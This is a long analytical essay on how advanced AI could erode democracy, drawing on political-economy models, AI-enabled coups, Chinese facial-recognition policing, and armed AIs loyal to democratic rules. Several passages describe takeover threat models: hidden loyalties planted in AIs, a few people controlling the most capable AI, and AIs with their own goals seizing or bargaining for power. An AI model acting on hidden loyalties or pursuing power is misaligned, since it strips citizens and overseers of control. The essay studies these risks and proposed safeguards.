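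### States that do not need taxpayers

The oil states mentioned earlier are rentier states, which get most of their income from rents, such as money from selling oil abroad, instead of taxes. Their rulers can use this money to buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could put every state in a similar position. They say people keep governments responsive both explicitly, through means such as voting and public consultation, and implicitly, because governments need people to pay taxes, run offices, serve in the police and army, and interpret the law. They think the implicit influence may be more important, but that people overlook it because no state has ever been without it.

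People could lose this influence without anyone planning it, because governments would have ordinary reasons to replace them with AI, such as saving money, keeping up with rival states, and having officials who take no bribes and build no power base. As AI took over more of the economy, taxes would come from AI profits instead of wages, and governments would lose a reason to invest in their citizens. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them, draft laws and even explain existing law. Citizens would find decisions harder to understand, and their protests would be less effective. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and note that such a state might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services than states have today. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, the state would pursue its own survival and treat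 people as a nuisance.

The comparison with oil states has weaknesses. As the previous section described, Treisman found that oil income made democracies more likely to fail in only one of several datasets. Goldstein and Salib also argue that the original theory of rentier states does not cover this case. They quote Hazem Beblawi, the economist who developed the theory, who required that the rent come from outside the country and that only a few people be involved in earning it. A Gulf monarchy that owns its oil meets these conditions, but a country that taxes privately owned AI does not, because its government still needs the owners to pay. If the owners refused or shut down production, the state would lose revenue, much as it does in a strike.

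This leverage belongs to owners, however, and most people own very little. Growiec and colleagues report that the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, is 0.42 for income in the United States before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for ownership of public stocks. A government that depended on the owners of AI might listen closely to a few thousand people. Goldstein and Salib answer that ownership also depends on policy, because people who receive large transfers can buy shares. This may be true, but it assumes voters can first obtain the transfers.

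Even the owners may have less leverage than strikers. A government cannot easily force a million people to work well, but if it seized a data centre and the AIs obeyed whoever controlled it, production could continue. Goldstein and Salib partly accept this elsewhere, arguing that a democracy could easily expropriate a company that owned all the AI labour, though growth would suffer somewhat. If that is easy, the state does not depend much on the owners either, and only elections would keep it responsive.

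Goldstein and Salib also question whether human work would lose its value. Even if AIs are better at everything, people may still find work in the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest, because AIs would have more valuable things to do. Wages could then be high, unless people and AIs competed for scarce resources that people need to live. But wages could be high even if AIs could replace workers at slightly higher cost. Those workers would have little power over the government, because a strike is effective when the work is hard to replace.

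### The prize and the odds

Automation could make people more or less willing to revolt, and a small change to the first model shows why. Suppose that a revolt may fail and that failed rebels get nothing. If a revolt succeeds with probability *p* and destroys a share *d* of output, the poor gain on average from revolting when *p* × (1 − *d*) is greater than their present share of output, including any transfers. The lowest chance of success that makes revolt worthwhile is therefore their present share divided by 1 − *d*.

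| Invented case | Poor's present share | Output left after a revolt | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy that needs workers | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| Automated economy, few transfers | 10% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Automated economy, larger transfers | 30% | 80% | 37.5% |
| Automated economy, most machines useless to the rebels | 10% | 20% | 50% |

When the poor's share of output falls from 60% to 10%, they have much more to gain from a revolt, so it becomes worthwhile at a much lower chance of success. But automation may also reduce that chance. Suppose it is 40% before automation, which is too low for a revolt to pay when the poor receive 60% of output. If automated surveillance and policing then cut the chance to 20%, a revolt does pay for poor people receiving only 10%, and the rich would have to hand over another 6% of output to prevent it. If the chance falls to 5%, a revolt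 does not pay, and the rich could reduce the poor's share from 10% to just over 4% without provoking one. We cannot determine from the model alone which of these will happen.

People who live comfortably on a small share of a very rich economy may also be unwilling to gamble everything for more. If the value they place on income rises only with its square root, the chance of success needed to make revolt worthwhile in the second case rises from 12.5% to about 35%. Modest transfers could therefore keep the peace in a rich automated society, even if they left most people with a very small share of its wealth.

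A revolt's chance of success depends partly on whether people can coordinate, and recent technology seems to have helped governments more than their opponents. Protesters need to know that others will join them. Ova argues that a crowded square or a single television channel makes this obvious to everyone at once, whereas personalised feeds can leave a million people unaware that they share a grievance. Boix notes that later research gave little support to early hopes that the internet would be a tool of liberation. Governments can use data from these technologies to learn what people want, identify opponents, and arrest a few organisers instead of attacking a crowd, which would risk a backlash. By 2017, according to Boix, China's surveillance network had 176 million cameras.

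Goldstein and Salib think the risk of revolution could also rise. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, according to which technology may make very destructive weapons cheap enough for ordinary people to obtain. But a weapon that lets a few people do enormous damage does not necessarily help a majority win the vote. In Buchheim and Ulbricht's model, rulers reform because reform leaves too few opponents for a revolt to succeed. If a handful of people could still destroy a city, giving the vote to everyone else would not remove the danger, and rulers might choose more surveillance instead.

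Goldstein and Salib also suggest that AIs might have goals of their own and bargain with rulers as workers once did. This would limit a ruler's power, but the concessions would go to the AIs, and ordinary people would benefit only if they and the AIs wanted similar things.

The order in which machines replace people could matter as much as the final result. If they replace office workers well before soldiers and police, there will be a period when many people have suddenly lost income and revolt is still feasible. Ova estimates that this period might last less than a decade. Citizens would know that their bargaining power was about to disappear for good, so they would have good reason to reject promises and demand something permanent. If machines replace the police first, that period may never come. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment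 rely on the idea of uninterrupted technological progress. Serious unrest during the transition could interrupt it.

### Whether wealth protects democracy

Boix is more hopeful about rich democracies. He counts 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, half of them in countries with incomes below $2,500 per head and none in countries above $10,000. AI should make rich countries richer still. He explains the pattern partly by the fact that extra money matters little to people who already have plenty, so the wealthy in a rich country have less reason to want a dictator who would lower their taxes. Boix also cites research on countries since 1900 which found that high development cancels the harm that inequality does to democratic stability.

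But Boix himself has doubts about whether wealth itself protected democracies. In a talk that the Centre for the Governance of AI published as *Carles Boix and Sir Tim Besley on Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads*, he put the yearly chance of breakdown at about 6% for poor democracies and close to zero for very rich ones. His preferred explanation was that development had made incomes more equal, which reduced social conflict. If equality protected these democracies, AI could remove that protection by making incomes less equal, even as it raised average incomes. The two explanations are hard to separate because the rich countries of the twentieth century were mostly fairly equal as well.

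How much inequality grows depends on how far automation goes. Boix thought the most likely outcome was "quasi-automation", in which AI replaces everyone except very highly skilled workers. Education could then still move some people into good jobs, but not under full automation, where the only division left would be between people who own capital and people who don't. Growiec and colleagues conclude that once AI can do all essential work, only policies that spread the ownership of capital or the income from it lastingly reduce inequality.

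Boix expects elections to produce such policies, because politicians who ignore a large group of struggling voters lose office. He calls this re-equilibration. This was easier in the twentieth century because employers also wanted healthy and educated workers. AI companies that employ few people would have little reason to support public spending, and their owners could spend money to resist it. Boix reports that the richest 0.01% of American households made 10 to 15% of contributions to federal election campaigns until the early 1990s, and 40% in 2012.

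He is much more pessimistic about poorer countries. Many of them grew by offering cheap labour to foreign manufacturers, who could move their factories back to rich countries once robots did the work. Poor democracies would become more fragile, and autocracies less likely to democratise. The share of countries that are democracies could therefore shrink even if every rich democracy survived.

### Whether votes still bind

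The hopeful replies all rely on elections. Goldstein and Salib argue that voters do not want to starve, and that if AI displaced most workers, a majority would demand redistribution. Boix relies on politicians' fear of losing office. These are good reasons to expect generous policies in a country where the government still obeys election results. They do not explain why a government, or a company that controlled most of the economy, would keep obeying those results once it had nothing to fear from voters.

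In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, extending the vote was a credible promise because reversing it would have required a coup. Coups were risky partly because people could strike, fill the streets or refuse orders. If automation removes those risks, a law extending the vote becomes more like the promises of money that the poor had good reason not to believe. Buchheim and Ulbricht's model cannot show what would happen next, because its insiders can admit people to power but not expel them.

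Existing democracies would not necessarily collapse quickly. Someone would have to be willing and able to ignore an election, and in an old democracy officials, judges and most politicians have spent their careers following the results. Norway, which Goldstein and Salib mention, has great oil wealth and a government that still answers to its voters, but it was already a democracy when it found its oil. A dictator who no longer needs workers can stay in power without breaking any rules or habits, by continuing to refuse free elections. Automation is therefore more likely to prevent new democracies than to destroy old ones, at least at first.

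Citizens of democracies could use their bargaining power while they still have it to obtain protections that would outlast it. *Position* (2026) urges governments to pass a form of robot tax, called a token tax, before they lose their incentive to look after their citizens. But a future government could easily repeal the tax or stop the payments it funds. Boix suggests giving every person some capital at birth, which might be harder to undo because a government would have to confiscate property from the whole population. But property rights also depend on courts and police. Citizens would gain more lasting protection from a say over who commands the machines that replace the police and the army.

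## Soldiers, officials and the people a ruler needs

### Why large coalitions get public goods

A ruler cannot collect taxes, guard a border or break up a crowd alone, so he has to keep some people willing to do it for him. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, builds its selectorate theory on this fact. The theory classifies regimes by the size of two groups. The selectorate is everyone who has a part in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the members of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, most adults belong to the selectorate, and just over half of them can form a winning coalition. In a monarchy, both groups are small, perhaps the nobility and just over half of the nobles. A modern dictatorship often has a large selectorate, such as the members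 of a ruling party, but a small winning coalition.

Suppose a ruler has 100 million to spend on staying in power. He can divide it among his backers or spend it on a public good, which benefits everyone at once, such as clean water worth 500 to each resident. A thousand backers would get 100,000 each and much prefer the cash, but a million would get only 100 each and prefer the water. In general, if the budget is *B* and the public good is worth *v* to each person, the public good is the better way to keep power once the coalition of backers is larger than *B*/*v*, which here is 200,000 people. Similarly, Goldstein and Salib explain that a small coalition hardly minds a tax rise, because the ruler can more than repay its members with money taken from everyone else.

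A ruler can replace a backer more easily when the selectorate is larger. Suppose one of the 1,000 backers considers switching to a rival, who would also need 1,000. If the rival could choose them from a million party members, the backer would have a one in a thousand chance of a place in the new coalition, so switching would be worth only about 100 to him on average. The ruler could buy his loyalty for little more than that and pocket nearly all of the budget. If the rival had to choose from 2,000 nobles, the chance would be one in two, and loyalty would cost about 50,000. These figures do not include any special reward for switching sides, but they show why a dictator may want millions more party members than he needs.

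Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why advanced technology would weaken a democratic leader's incentive to provide public goods. That seems right as long as the winning coalition stays large, but the coalition's size is a given in the theory. A president needs the votes of half the electorate only if he would have to leave office without them. If he tried to stay, soldiers, police and officials would have to decide whether to keep obeying him. Their choices help determine whether the voters are really his winning coalition.

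### Mass armies and the vote

Rulers have needed soldiers both for their numbers and for their obedience. The need for numbers may have helped to spread the vote. In *War and Endogenous Democracy*, Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) note that many extensions of the vote in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries came during or just after major wars. They argue that a mass army is effective only if its conscripts are willing to fight hard, which depends on what they expect to gain. If soldiers doubt that the ruling elite will share its wealth after the war, the elite has to give them the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson's model is similar, except that the elite shares power to prevent a revolt rather than to motivate soldiers.

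In *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues tested the connection between conscription and democracy with data from countries around the world since the Napoleonic Wars. They define conscription as forced recruitment for temporary service with little or no pay, in states that depend on it to fill their armies. They found that conscription made countries more likely to extend the vote to more men, but that its relationship with democratisation was more complicated than commonly believed.

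A government can let every man vote in elections that decide nothing, so a wider vote is not the same as democracy. The Soviet Union, for example, conscripted millions of men and held elections with one candidate per seat. Wars also bring defeat, debt and revolution, any of which can topple a regime, so it is hard to isolate the effect of needing soldiers. And conscription cannot directly explain why women gained the vote, although many gained it soon after the First World War, during which they had replaced men in factories and offices.

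The rise and decline of mass armies also depended on technology. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and concluded that railways made mass armies possible by letting states move and supply so many men, and that precise long-range weapons later made such armies less useful. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and France suspended conscription around the turn of the century, and both kept holding free elections. Established democracies can evidently survive without mass armies, although both countries kept professional soldiers, who can still refuse an order.

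### When nobody has to agree

Soldiers and officials have sometimes decided who governs by refusing to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take power from Gorbachev, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. In January 2021, Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, turned down President Trump's request to "find" enough votes to reverse the state's election result. But one refusal is often not enough. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters, so his superiors replaced him and the army cleared the streets anyway.

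If a coup needs 20 commanders and each has an independent 80% chance of going along with it, the chance that all 20 agree is about 1%, compared with 64% if it needs only two. Real commanders watch one another and tend to join the side they expect to win, so the chance with 20 is higher than 1%, but finding 20 willing people is still much harder than finding two.

AI could make the number of people a ruler needs very small. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways this could happen. The head of a government or company could make a workforce of AIs loyal to himself. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into AIs that other people then trust with important work. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves. Elected leaders could be among the plotters. The proposed safeguards include rules about whose orders AIs may follow, audits to look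 for hidden loyalties, and access to the most capable AI for several independent groups.

Replacing soldiers and officials would also change what a ruler does once in power. Suppose a regime depends on 300,000 of them. In the earlier example, it would do better to provide clean water than cash, which would be worth only 333 to each. If machines replaced all but 10,000, cash would be worth 10,000 to each, and the ruler would have no political reason to provide the water. Most citizens were never in his coalition, but they had benefited because its size made clean water the better choice.

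The ruler would still need a coalition of people to repair the machines, supply their chips and update their software, and any of these people might be able to stop the machines working. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who seizes power through AIs also has to trust them, because he cannot easily use humans to keep them in check, and that this makes it easier for AIs with other goals to take power for themselves. A cautious dictator might therefore keep some human troops as insurance, which would leave a few people able to refuse him. But a few hundred engineers and guards are much easier to pay and watch than an army, and they have little reason to demand votes for everyone else.

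### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Unarmed machines can reduce a ruler's need for police. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether facial-recognition AI helped local governments in China control unrest. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and matched them with records of about three million government contracts. Police and other security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI in the three months after unrest in their area, along with more of the high-resolution cameras that supply its images.

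It was harder to test whether the technology worked. Police bought it where they expected trouble, so comparing places with more and less of it would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead used the weather. When there was unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder or rain affected whether it also broke out in a given prefecture, an administrative area below the province. They estimated how much unrest the weather would normally produce, then checked whether the same weather produced less in prefectures that had already bought more police AI.

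A stock of police AI one standard deviation larger, which is roughly the typical gap between a prefecture and the average, cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in AI and cameras together cut it by at least half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect, so it is less likely that some places were calmer simply because their governments were more modern. A year after police departments bought the technology, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

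The contracts also helped the companies. Within two years of receiving a first security contract that followed unrest, firms had produced about ten more software products, a 49% increase, including some for commercial customers. They were also more likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can strengthen each other, which weakens the old hope that dictators must choose between control and advanced technology.

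The evidence for suppression is less solid than the headline figure suggests. Although the weather was close to random, AI purchases were not, so places that bought more AI may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. In the simplest version of the analysis, the one-quarter reduction is statistically significant only at the 10% level, though the evidence is stronger when the researchers account for population. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests. Fewer public protests also do not mean that people were more content, or that the regime would survive a crisis that would otherwise have brought it down. Beraja and colleagues say that China's stability does not rest mainly on AI, at least so far. Human officers still had to act on what the software found, so the study does not show what would happen if no humans were needed.

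### An overbearing state or a powerless one

More effective policing can push a country out of what Acemoglu and Robinson call the narrow corridor, the range in which state and society are strong enough to restrain each other. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies the idea to AI that can match skilled people at nearly all mental work. The corridor lies between the "despotic Leviathan", a state too strong for society to resist, and the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights. It is narrow because governments and private groups both keep trying to gain power, and new technology can suddenly help one more than the other.

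Cheap monitoring could push a country towards despotism. Laws often work only because nobody enforces them fully. American drivers, for example, regularly roll through stop signs at empty junctions, and police mostly ignore it. Tesla's driving software learned the habit from them, and in 2022 the federal road safety agency made the company recall it. Bullock and colleagues warn that AI could enforce laws just as perfectly on people, and could remove the discretion that lets laws adapt. Campaigners for the vote have often held illegal meetings and marches, and a government that could punish every small offence could stop such a movement before it grew.

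AI could also replace the officials who exercise that discretion. Bullock and colleagues expect many civil servants to supervise large numbers of AI agents, and note that human officials have motives and loyalties that AIs may not reliably share. A ministry might need only a few people to approve an order that thousands once had to carry out.

A country could leave the corridor on the other side if private groups gained more from AI than the government did. People could use it to hide money, invent identities or generate more transactions than regulators could follow. Organisations built around thousands of AI agents might also provide services better than the state, so citizens saw less reason to obey it. Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that even the strictest authoritarian governments will fail to hold autonomous AI to account. Large companies can move between countries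 more easily than law enforcement can, and governments depend on some of them for security and surveillance.

Veitch's argument is mostly conceptual, and the Chinese evidence points the other way for at least one technology, since the state bought facial recognition and gained some control from it. But states may find it easier to use AI to watch crowds than to control AI agents that move money across borders. The same government could be able to track every protester but unable to tax or restrain the company that runs its software. In selectorate theory's terms, that company would have joined the winning coalition, and voters could then change the government without changing who has power over it.

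A powerless state could also lead to an overbearing one. People who fear disorder may accept surveillance they would otherwise reject, and a private group strong enough to defy the government may also be able to take it over. Bullock and colleagues recommend keeping humans in meaningful control of public decisions and using technologies that protect privacy. These measures would help, but only if someone could enforce them against whoever commands the machines.

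### Armed AIs loyal to the rules

The most direct proposed solution to that problem is to build armed AIs that are loyal to democratic rules rather than to any person. They would follow lawful orders from an elected government but refuse to help anyone cancel an election or arrest the opposition. The main argument for this is that the alternatives are weak. A president who alone commands the machines can seize power whenever he likes, and if the speaker of the legislature and the military chiefs must also agree, they can all seize it together. An army could not fight if voters had to approve every order with personal digital keys.

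AI soldiers might be better than human soldiers in some respects. Armies have overthrown many elected governments, often because officers wanted power or money. Nobody could bribe an AI soldier with money or threaten its family, and engineers could test how it responds to thousands of hypothetical orders before arming it.

Problems arise when people disagree about what the rules require. In January 2019, Nicolás Maduro and Juan Guaidó both claimed to be Venezuela's lawful president, and both appealed to the constitution. The highest court, which Maduro's allies controlled, sided with him, and so did the army. AI soldiers that deferred to the court would also have backed Maduro, but if they had judged the matter for themselves, they would have been choosing the president.

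Loyalty to the letter of the law would also offer little protection from leaders who destroy democracy by legal means. In 1933 the German parliament voted, by the two-thirds majority the constitution required, to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. An army that checked only the vote count would have accepted the result, even though the police had already arrested many Communist deputies and Nazi stormtroopers were in the building to intimidate the rest.

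Designers could instead make the AIs loyal to the spirit of democracy, but this would give the AIs much more discretion. Turkey's army long saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic that Kemal Atatürk founded, and it removed elected governments in 1960 and 1980 in the name of protecting the state. An AI army with a similar mission could overrule voters while faithfully following its instructions. It would then be acting more like a ruler than a soldier, which raises the question of whether AIs should govern at all.

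Someone would also need the power to change the rules, because designers make mistakes and countries amend their constitutions. Suppose nine institutions each hold a key, and any seven can together alter the AIs' instructions. Seven of them could take control of the army, while any three could block a necessary repair. Requiring eight keys would make a takeover harder but would let any two institutions block a repair. Either requirement would offer little protection if one party could appoint most of the keyholders. The keyholders would also have to trust the engineers who wrote each update, since few of them could recognise a hidden loyalty in it.

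Human soldiers each decide whether to obey a terrible order, and a commander cannot be sure in advance how many will refuse. They have relatives among the civilians and hear the same arguments as everyone else, so their views can change along with public opinion. A million copies of one AI would tend to make the same decision. They would all refuse an illegal order if their design were sound, which no human army could guarantee, but they might all obey if it had a flaw.

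A safer arrangement would use AIs from several independent makers and keep enough human soldiers and officers in important positions that no one could seize power without them. It would be slower and more expensive, and governments would be tempted to drop it in an emergency. But it would not depend on getting one design right, and would keep some of the uncertainty that now deters plotters.

Neither arrangement would do much for people who already live under a dictator, because he would choose machines that obeyed him personally over soldiers that might refuse him. He would also no longer have to offer anyone the vote in return for fighting. Democracies could influence this only indirectly, for example by refusing to sell him such machines, though China already exports surveillance technology to other autocracies. Armed AIs loyal to democratic rules might therefore make existing democracies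 last longer, but they would not help new ones appear.

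## Why the losers of elections accept defeat

### The value of another chance

Soldiers have to choose a side only when a politician refuses to accept an election result. In established democracies, losers rarely do this. The losing party goes into opposition and prepares for the next election, even if it has millions of angry supporters and still commands the army when it loses.

Losers can accept defeat even if they don't value democracy for its own sake, as Przeworski argues in his 1999 essay *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*. He imagines a country that chooses its government by tossing a coin. The winner takes office and most of the spoils, and the two sides toss again when the term ends. The loser might gain by rebelling now, but he does better to wait if his chances in later tosses are good enough. The winner also has a reason to toss again, because refusing could start a fight.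 Such an arrangement is self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps to it out of self-interest as long as it expects the other to do the same.

A simple version of his condition uses four quantities. Office is worth 1 a term, and being out of office is worth nothing. The discount factor *δ* is how much a benefit next term counts compared with the same benefit now. A loser who accepts defeat has a chance *p* of winning each later election. A loser who fights has a chance *q* of taking office immediately and for good, but pays a cost *c* whether or not he succeeds. He accepts defeat if

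*δp*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *q*/(1 − *δ*) − *c*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *δ* is 0.8, so permanent office is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If a fight has a 0.3 chance of success and does the party 0.5 worth of harm, fighting is worth 0.3 × 5 − 0.5 = 1.0. Accepting is worth 4*p*, which is 2.0 if the party has an even chance in each later election but only 0.4 if its chance is one in ten. Accepting is worth more than fighting only if that chance is above one in four. A party that expects to remain a small minority therefore has much less reason to accept defeat than one that has just lost narrowly.

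The government may be the one that loses the election. If control of the police and army raises its chance of winning a fight from 0.3 to 0.6, fighting is worth 2.5, and even an equal chance of winning each later election is not enough to make it leave.

In *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, Fearon (2006) works out when both parties would rather hold elections than fight. Suppose a fight would destroy 20% of the value of office, and one party would win it four times out of five. Fighting would then get that party, on average, 80% of the remaining value, or 64% of the original, so it prefers elections only if it wins at least 64% of them. By the same calculation, the weaker party has to win at least 16%. Democracy is therefore possible only if the stronger party wins between 64% and 84% of elections. If a fight would destroy only 5% of the value, the range shrinks to between 76% and 81%. The less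 destructive a fight would be, the more closely each party's share of election wins has to match its chance of winning a fight.

Przeworski's data on past democracies fit the idea that losers accept defeat when they have a real chance of winning later. Democracies were more likely to fail when one party held over two thirds of the seats in the legislature, and they were most stable when the head of government changed every two to five years. The expected lifespan of a parliamentary democracy was 72 years, compared with 21 for a presidential one. He suspects presidential democracies fail sooner because sitting presidents are hard to beat. Two out of three who run again win. These patterns don't prove the theory, since a party may hold two thirds of the seats because it has already begun to rig elections.

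### Why vote instead of tossing a coin

If elections only gave each side a turn in office, a coin toss would work just as well, and cautious parties might prefer a fixed division of the benefits of power. Przeworski argues that no agreement could cover every issue a government will face. Whoever decided the remaining issues could use that power to weaken everyone else, so the parties take turns deciding them.

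He also thinks that when people are about equally strong and equally armed, votes show roughly who would win a fight, because the side with more voters also has more fighters. He admits that this stops being true once fighting becomes professional and technical. If force were automated, votes would no longer show who would win at all. They would still show who was angry and about what, but a government that commanded the machines might not need to care.

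Fearon thinks elections are far too elaborate to be a substitute for a coin toss. He has a similar objection to Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, because a dictator with a median income would choose the same tax rate as the median voter. He argues instead that elections help citizens act together against a ruler.

### Knowing when to resist

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. In its game, a ruler can violate the rights of either of two groups of citizens. Any group that resists suffers some loss, and resistance works only if both groups take part.

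Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the ruler takes 3 from group A and that each group loses 1 if it resists. Group B has lost nothing so far, but if it does not help A, A will not help B in future, and the ruler can take 3 from B in every later term. With a discount factor of 0.8, that is equivalent to losing 12 today, so B should accept a loss of 1 to help A, even if the ruler offers B everything he has just taken from A. But if each group expects the other not to resist, neither will, because a group that resists alone loses 1 and achieves nothing. Both patterns are stable, so citizens who could easily defeat a ruler together may put up with him for decades.

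They also have to agree on what counts as a violation. If A sees a stolen election where B sees a court correcting a fraud, they will not resist together, however much both value democracy.

Fearon extends the game to a large population in which each person knows only how the ruler has treated them. Removing the ruler takes many protesters, and people notice a protest only if it reaches a certain size. The ruler can then safely cheat any one person, because nobody else will notice that person's protest. This is true of every citizen, so the ruler keeps everything in any outcome without protests.

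Elections solve the problem of coordinating protest against a ruler in two ways. First, everyone can see whether an election took place on the expected date, so if it is cancelled, people know when to protest and know that others have seen the same thing. Fearon (2011) emphasises this role of the calendar and of known rules in the published version of his paper. Second, the vote count combines what millions of people separately know about the ruler's conduct. A ruler who loses and expects a revolt if he stays will leave, so the country avoids a revolt.

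Even then, citizens cannot get everything they want, because a ruler can always take the whole budget once and let them throw him out. He will behave well only if that gets him at least as much, which with a discount factor of 0.8 means keeping a fifth of the budget each term. This assumes that citizens can still remove him after he has taken everything.

Quiet cheating is harder to resist than a cancelled election, because people may not know how many others have noticed the cheating. Little, Tucker and LaGatta (2013), in *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power*, find that incumbents can have reason to follow the rules even after a close result, but only if citizens know enough about one another's preferences to coordinate. Citizens learn little about those preferences from a result that nobody trusts.

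Elections might also survive without any threat from citizens. Bidner and Francois (2014) built a model in which members of a ruling elite move to competitive elections for their own reasons, without redistributing income or representing voters. In the later version, *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016), elections are a better way for elites to share power than the alternatives, even if citizens can never rebel. This suggests that elections could outlast the power of ordinary people to strike or revolt. But such elections protect members of the elite from one another and might do very little for anyone else.

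### How many voters punish their own side

In Weingast's game, group B has to oppose a ruler who treats it well. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) tested a much milder version, in which voters only had to reject a candidate from their own party.

In August and September 2018, 1,691 Americans each made 16 choices between pairs of invented candidates for a state legislature. The researchers varied the candidates' party, policies, age and other details at random. Some candidates also took an undemocratic position, such as saying that a governor from their party should ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed. The descriptions avoided loaded terms like "voter suppression". In a survey one to three weeks earlier, the great majority of the same participants had recognised these positions as undemocratic.

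Taking an undemocratic position cut a candidate's average vote share from 50% to 38.3%. The loss was about 3.5 points when Graham and Svolik looked only at combinations of party and policy that are common in real elections. When the undemocratic candidate came from the voter's own party and the opponent from the other, support for the voter's party fell from 63.1% to 54.8%, so only about 13% of the people who would have backed their party's candidate switched sides. Voters punished extramarital affairs and unpaid taxes more severely.

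Democrats and Republicans showed about the same double standard, each punishing the other party's candidates more than their own for undemocratic positions. Voters who saw little difference between the candidates' policies punished such positions about four times as much as those who strongly preferred one candidate's policies. Polarisation therefore makes voters less likely to punish undemocratic candidates, because voting for the other side means giving up more of the policies they want.

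Graham and Svolik found a similar pattern in a real election. Just before Montana's 2017 special election for Congress, one of the two main candidates assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, so the researchers could compare their votes with those cast on election day. He lost support only in politically moderate precincts.

The experiment deals with small and often legal violations, because these are how elected politicians usually weaken democracy. It does not show that Americans would accept a cancelled election, which is much easier to recognise and could lead people to protest as well as vote. A loss of 3.5 points can decide a close race but would not worry a politician in a safe seat.

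Later studies support the main finding, with some qualifications. Scoggins (2022), in *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?*, combined the results of many such experiments and found that voters reliably punish undemocratic conduct on average, but that an important subset of contests departs from this average. Some voters may not see a violation at all. Wunsch, Jacob and Derksen (2025), in *The Demand Side of Democratic Backsliding*, found in a Polish experiment that people differ in what they mean by democracy, and that some overlook violations as a result.

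Voters may also tolerate cheating because they expect the other side to cheat. FORRT's *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, describes a 2025 German study by Freitag and colleagues. When they corrected people's mistaken beliefs about how committed their opponents were to democracy, average willingness to break democratic norms fell from 0.25 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. This fits the coordination game, in which keeping to the rules makes sense only if others will too. The result is also encouraging, because beliefs about opponents are easier to change than party loyalty.

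### What advanced AI could change

Przeworski, Weingast and Fearon developed these models without AI in mind, so applying them to AI is an inference. The table changes the numbers in the earlier illustration to show how AI could affect a loser's choice. In every row but the last, the loser has an even chance of winning each later election that is still open.

| Invented case | Value of accepting | Value of fighting |
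|---|---|---|
| Original case | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Each term gives the party in office a 60% chance of a permanent lead | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Surveillance cuts an opposition's chance in a fight to 10% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Surveillance raises a defeated government's chance in a fight to 90% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Losers receive 0.6 in each term out of office, but have only a one in ten chance in later elections | 3.2 | 1.0 |

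The most dangerous change would be one party gaining a lead that the next election could not reverse. A party that held office when AI became far more capable might use the AI to control the security services or to find and remove opponents. Goldstein and Salib agree with Przeworski that losers accept defeat because they expect later chances to win, and add that this makes every policy provisional. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* quotes Przeworski's test for a secure democracy, which is that losers want only to try again under the conditions in which they lost. If one party gained an irreversible lead, the losers could never compete under those conditions again.

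In the illustration, losers start to fight once the chance of such a lead in any one term is above 50%. If they had a 45% chance of winning a fight instead of 30%, they would start once the chance of such a lead was above 12.5%. Parties act on what they expect, so the lead would not have to be real. Both sides would also have more reason to cheat before the vote.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that one group could become so dominant in a democracy, because regular elections, separated powers and individual rights exist to prevent it. This argument is partly circular, since elections prevent dominance only while losers and governments respect them. Extending shared access to the most capable AI, already mentioned as a safeguard against coups, to opposition parties would be a more practical protection, because winning one election would then matter less.

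Surveillance would leave an opposition with no hope of winning a fight, so it would accept almost any election result, and peaceful defeats would no longer be a sign that elections were fair. A defeated government, by contrast, would have less reason to leave office. Przeworski points out that rulers learn from elections who would resist them and why, while dictators need secret police to find out. Cheap surveillance would give a ruler much of this information without the risk of losing office.

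Fearon also notes that a government may be able to suppress small protests before most people hear of them. AI could make this easier, but a government could not easily hide a cancelled election. A careful ruler would therefore hold the election and interfere with it in less visible ways, such as disqualifying candidates or using AI to persuade voters. Citizens could also use AI to check counts and compare reports of fraud from thousands of polling stations, but this would help only if people on both sides trusted the findings.

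Economic growth could make defeat easier to accept. In Przeworski's model (*Democracy as an equilibrium*, 2005), rich democracies survive because people have too much to lose by turning against them, and they can redistribute more income without endangering democracy. If AI made a country much richer, a party could lose repeatedly while its supporters still lived well, as in the last row of the table.

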